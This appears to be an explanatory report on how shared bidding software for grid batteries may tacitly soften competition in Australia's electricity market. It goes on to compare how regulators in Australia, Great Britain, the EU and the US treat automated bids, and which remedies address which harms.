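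Eschenbaum tested 46,677 changes to energy bids to find the weight that best explained why batteries had passed up these profits. This weight was close to 1 when a provider controlled about 30–70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. The lowest estimate in this range was 0.74, for Mosaic at a share of 30–40%.

Below 30%, counting rivals' profits hardly improved the explanation. Such a threshold makes sense because if G sold only 60 MW, it would lose A$10 when F offered its energy, and even a weight of 1 on G's profit could not explain why F gave up A$20. Above 70%, too few intervals involved several owners to draw reliable conclusions. These shares count only batteries, and 30–70% corresponds to about 20–60% of a region's installed battery capacity.

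The test covers only 19 batteries, 12 with Autobidder and seven with Mosaic, because it needs at least two owners using the same software in the same region. It found no such effect in the frequency markets, but these batteries earned only about 0.1% of their evening revenue in those markets, so they had almost no revenue there to protect.

### Would any other group of rivals explain the bids as well?

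Every battery that is selling earns less when the price falls, so rivals with different software might explain F's restraint just as well as G does. To check this, Eschenbaum replaced the real group of same-software rivals with 500 placebo groups in turn. Each had the same number of batteries and a similar capacity, but its batteries had other owners and other software. None of the placebo groups explained the bids as well as the real group.

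The test adds up the squares of the profits that batteries passed up for no apparent reason. Counting the profits of the real group reduced this total by 19.6% for Autobidder and 9.7% for Mosaic. The placebo groups reduced it by 13.2% and 2.1% on average, so about two-thirds of the reduction for Autobidder also appears with unrelated batteries. For both providers, at least 80% of the total remains unexplained whichever group is counted. Much of the restraint must therefore have other causes, such as contracts, caution or errors in the estimated value of stored energy.

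The real and placebo groups are also imperfectly matched. The researcher matched them by installed capacity, but a battery's loss from a lower price depends on how much it is selling at that moment. Batteries with the same software bid alike, so the real group may have been selling more than the placebo group when the focal battery held back.

### Other explanations for the restraint

The result depends on the estimated value of stored energy. If F's software valued it at A$124 per MWh instead of A$100, holding back would be in the owner's own interest, without any concern for rivals. Eschenbaum calculated how large a hidden cost per MWh would have to be to explain the bids as well as concern for rivals does. For Mosaic, it would have to be A$8 to A$28, depending on its share of capacity. For Autobidder, it would have to be A$16 or A$59 in two ranges of market share, and in the other two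 no hidden cost, however large, would explain the bids as well.

Eschenbaum considers most of these costs implausibly large because changing the calculation's settings moved the estimated value of stored energy by at most A$11. But that figure measures only the estimate's numerical precision. A strict warranty or a more optimistic forecast could plausibly add between A$8 and A$28.

The cases in which no cost is high enough are also puzzling. They arise when a battery would have gained without selling more energy, although selling the same amount at a lower price normally earns less. The gain may come from another battery with the same owner, from the frequency markets or from an error in the simulation.

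Two further checks support the study. First, the test judges bids by actual outcomes, which the software could not know in advance. If this caused the result, the effect should be strongest for bids made long before dispatch. Instead, it was strongest for bids changed in the last 15 minutes, when forecasts are most accurate, and disappeared for bids more than an hour old. Second, the test should find a weight of 1 when the rival battery has the same owner. It did for Autobidder, but few Mosaic owners have two batteries in one region, so this check provides little evidence about Mosaic.

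The test uses only the bids, not the software that produced them, so it cannot show whether a provider deliberately protects its other customers or a shared setting happens to have the same effect. The sums involved give providers little motive to coordinate. In the intervals where counting rivals' profits reversed the best choice, owners gave up about A$34,000 a year and other batteries with the same software kept about A$65,000. By comparison, an average 100 MW battery earned about A$15 million in 2024, according to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, an article by Declan Kelly of the energy company Flow Power.

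### The A$5.5 million estimate

To estimate the cost to consumers, Eschenbaum calculated how much the price would have fallen if each bid had been changed in the way that was best for the battery's own owner. The price would have been A$1.28 per MWh lower in the median interval, A$2.70 lower on average and more than A$6 lower in a tenth of cases. Multiplying this difference by the region's demand gives about A$5.5 million a year, with A$3.1 million from Autobidder and A$2.4 million from Mosaic. The cost to consumers far exceeds the batteries' own gain because every generator receives the higher price. In the example, F's restraint leaves F and G A$5 better off together and costs buyers A$1,000.

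Eschenbaum calls the estimate conservative. It changes one battery's bid at a time, but several batteries holding back energy together would raise the price more, and the battery fleet is growing. It also leaves out six days of sustained extreme prices, when holding back energy could have had the largest effect.

But the estimate could also be too high, because a battery can sell its energy only once. If F sold another 10 MW at 6 pm, it would have less to sell at 7 pm, and the 7 pm price might be higher. The estimate counts only the effect on the 6 pm price. It also holds all other bids fixed, although rivals can respond within minutes.

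### Prices fell as batteries multiplied

The AER reports that average wholesale prices fell in every region of Australia's main market in 2025, while battery capacity grew from 2.2 GW to 6.1 GW. Prices fell by A$32.73 per MWh in Queensland and A$31.66 per MWh in New South Wales, according to the Australian Museum's *Power prices fall but risks remain for life after coal*. Total market revenue dropped from A$23.8 billion to A$19.6 billion. Eschenbaum's A$5.5 million is about 0.03% of that A$19.6 billion.

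The AER attributes the fall to new batteries, wind and solar power, and to fewer prices above A$5,000. It does not estimate how much each contributed. Prices were still higher than in 2021 everywhere except Queensland, largely because coal had become more expensive. The cost of frequency services was the lowest since 2016, mainly because batteries compete to provide them.

Batteries now set the price often enough for their bids to matter. *'One market into many'* (Heynes, 2026) reports that they set it 16.3% of the time in 2025, up from about 1% in 2021, and 25.5% of the time during Queensland's evening peak.

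Prices continued to fall in 2026. AEMO's *Renewables, batteries continue to reshape energy markets* (2026) reports the lowest average price for an April-to-June quarter since 2020. In the following quarter, prices were lower than a year earlier in every region, and South Australia's average fell from A$124 to A$76, according to the AER's *Monitoring performance and analysing trends*.

The AER found no sustained market power across the market, but found that ownership may influence how batteries bid. When supply was tight in New South Wales, batteries whose owners also had other plants offered less energy at low prices than stand-alone batteries did. Such owners earn more from their other plants when the price is high, so they have a reason to hold back battery output, whatever bidding software they use.

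### Why both findings can be true

The regulator compares prices with those of earlier years, while Eschenbaum compares them with what they would have been if every battery had served only its owner. Suppose an evening price is A$130 with the new batteries, but would be A$160 without them and A$128 if each of them served only its owner. The batteries have then lowered the price by A$30, and shared software keeps it A$2 higher than it would otherwise be.

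The industry's main argument is that bidding software makes it easier for small companies to enter the market. Kelly explains that entrants once had to pay for a team of traders, which kept small companies out. Every large battery now uses some kind of bidding platform, because trading by hand would be uncompetitive or need a large team. Fluence expects that by the end of 2027, companies new to bidding this kind of plant will control about 40% of some 10.5 GW of battery capacity. Eschenbaum's estimate excludes this benefit because it compares two ways of bidding with software, not a market with and without it.

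Kelly also doubts that tacit collusion is likely, because battery owners set their own limits and have different aims, and anyone can profit by departing from a common strategy. Fluence adds that human traders can override its software, and says that their influence was clear on several volatile days in June 2025. Eschenbaum excluded four days that month because prices were extreme, so the study mostly covers calmer periods, when traders probably intervene less. Eschenbaum also assumes that owners rarely change the software's bids, but does not measure how often they do.

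Owners may also struggle to notice that they could profit by departing from the common strategy. F's owner could earn A$20 more in five minutes by offering the extra energy, but to see this it would need an independent estimate of what the stored energy is worth. Estimating that value is a large part of what it pays the software provider to do.

The argument about entry also relies on the number of owners as a measure of competition. In Queensland and Victoria, battery capacity is more than twice as concentrated by software provider as by owner. Where Eschenbaum detected restraint, 83% of the rival profits protected by that restraint belonged to companies other than the one holding back. If that finding is right, a new owner that buys Autobidder or Mosaic adds less competition than its separate ownership suggests. Newer software providers such as OptiGrid could then affect prices as much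 as new batteries do.

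## Who is responsible for an automated bid, and what do regulators require?

The company in whose name a bid reaches the market is responsible for it, whether a trader, an optimiser or a learned policy chose the price. But a harmful bid can be legal. Cartel law targets agreements between competitors and manipulation law often depends on intent, and learned policies can raise prices without an agreement or intent. Australia and Great Britain have issued guidance on this problem, and the United States relies on general rules. Only the European Union has binding duties written for trading algorithms.

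### Agreement and intent

Suppose plants D and E, which have running costs of €50 per MWh, both bid the €90 cap. If their owners agreed on that price, they formed a cartel. If each owner bought its own software and the two programs learned to punish undercutting, customers pay the same €90 but the owners have made no agreement. Competition law also covers looser coordination, known as concerted practices, but this normally involves some contact between the companies.

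If two owners give their costs to the same provider, and its software sets both bids, investigators can look for coordination in the contracts and the code.

Software can also produce a price that nobody intended. Staff at AEMC describe two Amazon sellers of the book *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program charged 1.27 times its competitors' average price, and the other's charged 0.9983 times the lowest. Each round raised the price by about 27%, enough to take a $30 book to $22 million in 57 rounds. The price reached $23 million in 2011. AEMC's staff call this algorithmic collusion, but "accident" is a better description because nobody buys a book at that price.

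The table compares the rules on misleading or manipulative bids.

| | Does a breach require intent? | Duties specific to bidding algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A rebid may rest on an unreasonable belief if the bidder really holds it | Non-binding expectations |
| Great Britain | Not for completed manipulation | Non-binding guidance |
| European Union | Not for completed manipulation | Binding duties to notify, test, monitor and keep records |
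| United States | Yes, but recklessness is enough | None in the federal anti-manipulation rule |

### Australia: the staff paper

In a July 2024 paper on AI, which the commission published in September 2025, AEMC staff cite the legal researcher J. Chan, who argued in 2021 that Australian competition law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the electricity market. Chan proposed that generators notify the competition authority whenever they change their algorithms. The staff doubt that anyone could define a change precisely enough. If operators retrained the policies of all 52 batteries in Eschenbaum's study every night, the authority would receive about 19,000 notices a year.

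The market's own rules leave another gap. They ban false or misleading bids and let a company change a bid only when material conditions change. But according to the staff, a generator may rebid based on any belief it holds, even an unreasonable one.

This test is easy to apply to software that forecasts prices. The battery in the earlier example lowered its offer because its price forecast had dropped, and its owner can log that reason. A learned policy may turn the wind forecast, the time and the state of charge directly into a bid without forecasting a price. The owner can still find a reason by rerunning the policy with the old wind forecast. If the bid returns to its old level, the new wind forecast caused the change.

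The staff say policymakers face a "trilemma" because waiting for collusion to happen is unacceptable, detecting it may cost too much, and banning the software would forfeit its benefits. Later evidence weakens the concern about the cost of detection. Eschenbaum found indirect signs of coordination in public data, which suggests that a regulator could at least screen for suspicious bidding at moderate cost. The estimated harm of A$5.5 million a year also makes waiting less alarming than it seemed in 2024, although the number of batteries is growing quickly.

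The staff consider the market prone to collusion because one MWh is the same as another, demand barely reacts to price, and the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023. Bidders also know a lot about one another, because the market operator publishes data on network limits every five minutes and commercial services use them to estimate competitors' output for the rest of the day. The staff therefore recommend publishing only the information that bidders need to bid efficiently, and nothing that would reveal a competitor's ability to store or generate power.

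### Australia: the compliance bulletin

In August 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) published its expectations for companies that use autobidders. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026) states that a company remains liable for a non-compliant bid even if it bought the software from someone else. The provider may also be liable if it was directly or indirectly involved in the breach.

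The AER considers it riskier to send automated bids straight to the market when the company cannot check or adjust them. It expects companies to vet providers, adapt the software to their own plant and audit it regularly. It also expects each company to bid independently, based on its own equipment, constraints and commercial aims.

Eschenbaum's findings would be hard to reconcile with that last expectation. In the example of batteries F and G, F's owner would be responsible for the bid that protected G's profit, even though the owner lost money on that bid and probably could not tell. A provider that had programmed the software to protect G would be the more obvious target for an investigation.

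The AER also suggests that a log of the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each bidding decision would meet its requirements. For a neural network, the decision logic is presumably the exact version that was running, so the company would have to save a copy after every update.

The bulletin has no legal force, and the AER's suggestions on record-keeping will become binding only if it amends its rebidding guideline. The AER began to review that guideline in March 2026, then delayed further changes because the market operator had proposed pausing a related reform. That reform would bring batteries and customers that respond to prices into central dispatch.

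The bulletin defines auto-bidding as the use of an algorithm with pre-defined instructions or rules. This definition fits an optimiser better than a policy that updates itself every night. The mismatch matters little for liability, because the market rules apply however a company produces its bids, but AER could broaden the definition to cover such policies when it revises the guideline.

### Great Britain

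The British regulator Ofgem considers its existing rules adequate for AI, and its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), describes good practice without adding legal duties. A company cannot outsource responsibility to a supplier, and the use of AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach.

Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking competition law, and it can ask a court to disqualify directors for up to 15 years. Its guidance warns that IT directors and IT managers can also bear personal responsibility. An IT manager who buys bidding software therefore has a strong reason to ask the supplier what it does with competitors' data.

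Ofgem warns that using AI may break the ban on anti-competitive agreements if it has the effect of fixing bids or prices, or of exchanging sensitive information between competitors. The ban could cover a provider that uses several clients' private data to set all their bids. It is less clear whether it covers separate programs that learn to keep prices high, because the ban concerns agreements and concerted practices.

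Ofgem wants companies to keep an audit trail showing that they have tested their systems for breaches of competition law. It also acknowledges that AI systems, including those trained by reinforcement learning, cannot be fully tested or explained, and it does not prescribe a test. A company could run the punishment test from the seven-bus simulations on several copies of its own bidder. But the copies may behave differently with unfamiliar rivals, so passing the test would show that the company had taken care but would not rule out collusion.

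Ofgem may issue more guidance. In its call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), it asked how companies test and govern their AI systems, and whether they would find guidance for the energy sector useful. It then proposed such guidance in a consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. Like the existing document, the new guidance would describe good practice.

Yu's review makes recommendations in four areas, including clear governance for increasingly autonomous systems. The UK government plans to respond in a strategy on AI for clean energy, which may include changes to legislation or regulation. Its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), published on the same day as the review, describes the problem such rules would have to solve. Hundreds of programs responding to the same signal might distort a local price, and no single decision would explain it. The operator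 in the control room would be formally responsible but unable to follow what the software was doing. The government suggests introducing autonomy in stages, starting with a period of shadow operation.

### The European Union

In 2024, the EU revised REMIT, its regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. A company that trades by algorithm must now notify its national regulator and ACER. It must test and monitor its systems, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and prepare for failures. The regulator can require the company to describe its trading strategies and controls, and the company must keep enough records for the regulator to check compliance.

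These duties apply to any algorithm that determines the price, timing or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement, so they cover optimisers with fixed rules as well as learned policies. The regulation is meant to ensure that companies have controls such as a limit on purchase prices, which would have stopped batteries in South Australia from charging at the price cap. Great Britain kept the earlier version of REMIT when it left the EU, so these duties do not apply there.

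Both versions define manipulation largely by its effect. An order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Intent matters when an authority accuses a company of attempted manipulation. Software that inflated baselines could therefore put its owner in breach even if nobody intended it.

Tacit collusion is harder to fit into this definition of manipulation. D and E are willing to sell at €90, so their bids do not mislead anyone about supply. Manipulation also includes securing a price at an artificial level, unless the company has legitimate reasons and follows accepted practice, but a regulator would have to argue that €90 is artificial even though each owner is only running software that maximises its own profit.

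The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for bidding software. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which in electricity supply means AI that is a safety component in managing and operating the network. A program that bids on behalf of a battery or sets a retailer's tariff normally has no such role, but a learned safety layer that a network operator relies on might. The high-risk rules would also cover a retailer that uses AI to judge a household's creditworthiness before offering it a tariff. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

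### The United States

FERC's anti-manipulation rule bans fraud and deceit in connection with buying or selling wholesale electricity. FERC has to show that a company acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. At the Rumford paper mill, managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and such questions are the kind of evidence that helps show what a company knew. A learned policy that cut a mill's generation before every baseline period would not leave that kind of evidence.

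Recklessness could fill some of the gap. If a company finds in a simulator that its policy inflates baselines and deploys it anyway, it can hardly claim ignorance. A company that never ran the test would be in a stronger position, unless FERC could show that skipping it was itself reckless. The rule therefore gives careless developers some reason not to test.

US market operators can also act regardless of intent, by replacing an offer far above a supplier's costs with an estimate of those costs when the supplier has market power. If generator B offered all its power at €199, the operator would substitute its running cost of €60 and the price would fall to €60. This works whether B's bid came from a trader, a learned policy or tacit collusion. It is harder to apply to batteries, because their main cost is the profit they could make by selling later. An operator that estimates this profit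 at A$100 per MWh when it is really A$124 forces the battery to sell too early.

### Which remedy addresses which harm?

| Remedy | Harm it addresses | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human ability to override | Faults and absurd bids | Needs staff at all hours, and misses profitable misconduct |
| Audit logs | Breaches that depend on how the software chose a bid | Regulators need the skill to use them |
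| Limit on a provider's share | Coordination, errors and outages in shared software | Some owners cannot buy the product they prefer |
| Less disclosure | Tacit collusion between separate bidders | Less efficient bids and less outside scrutiny |
| More responsive demand | High prices, whatever the cause | New demand peaks, and payments that people can game |

A human override works best for obvious faults, such as a battery that charges when the price is at the cap. A trader who spent one minute on each five-minute interval would need almost five hours a day for a single battery, so checking every bid is unrealistic and software has to pick out the unusual ones. AEMC staff have heard that some companies have no trader on duty overnight when they use an autobidder, although the rules require them to have people available to respond to dispatch instructions. An override does little against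 collusion, because a trader has no reason to stop a bid that earns money.

Audit logs could reveal misconduct that a trader would never notice. Suppose G and H are identical batteries in the same region, and only G uses the same software as F. If F's software bids only for F's owner, it should respond to both in the same way. An auditor could rerun F's recorded decisions with G's and H's states of charge swapped. If F's bid changes, the software is treating the two rivals differently, and the provider has to explain why.

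This test requires complete records. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. The main cost is employing people who can analyse the records, since storage needs are small. At 100 kilobytes per rebid, Australia's 73 million rebids in 2025 would take up 7.3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

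AEMC's staff also suggest that each bid could state whether an autobidder produced it. Autobidders now make the vast majority of rebids for batteries and renewable plants, so this would add little information. The name of the autobidder's provider, which Eschenbaum had to infer, would be more useful and just as easy to add.

A limit on each provider's share would target the coordination that Eschenbaum detected only above a share of about 30%. It would also reduce the damage from an outage or a bad forecast at one provider. But a provider's share of the capacity priced near the market price changes every five minutes, so a regulator would probably have to limit installed capacity instead. The limit would cost more than the estimated A$5.5 million harm if worse software or higher fees cost the owners of the 52 batteries more than about A$106,000 a year each. Requiring providers to bid separately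 for each owner, and checking this with logs, would probably be cheaper.

Publishing less information makes it harder for bidders to see who undercut them. AEMC's staff mention delaying the publication of past bids, or publishing only the network limits that currently restrict trade. Australia's July 2025 reform instead increased the information published, after which bids improved but batteries with the same software rebid more in step. Secrecy would not stop D from noticing that E had undercut it, because D would suddenly sell nothing. It would also deprive outside researchers of the data that Eschenbaum used. Publishing bids after a few weeks would be a reasonable compromise, since rivals could no longer use them to punish undercutting quickly.

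More responsive demand helps limit both market power and collusion, without anyone having to prove intent. The drawbacks are new demand peaks and, where programmes pay for reductions, inflated consumption baselines. In Australia, the delayed reform that has held up the rebidding guideline is also meant to make demand more responsive.

Long-term contracts have a similar effect. If a generator has sold 80 of its 100 MW in advance at a fixed price, raising the wholesale price by A$50 per MWh earns it an extra A$1,000 an hour instead of A$5,000. AEMC's staff expect this protection to weaken over time, because a wholesale price that stays high eventually raises the price of new contracts.
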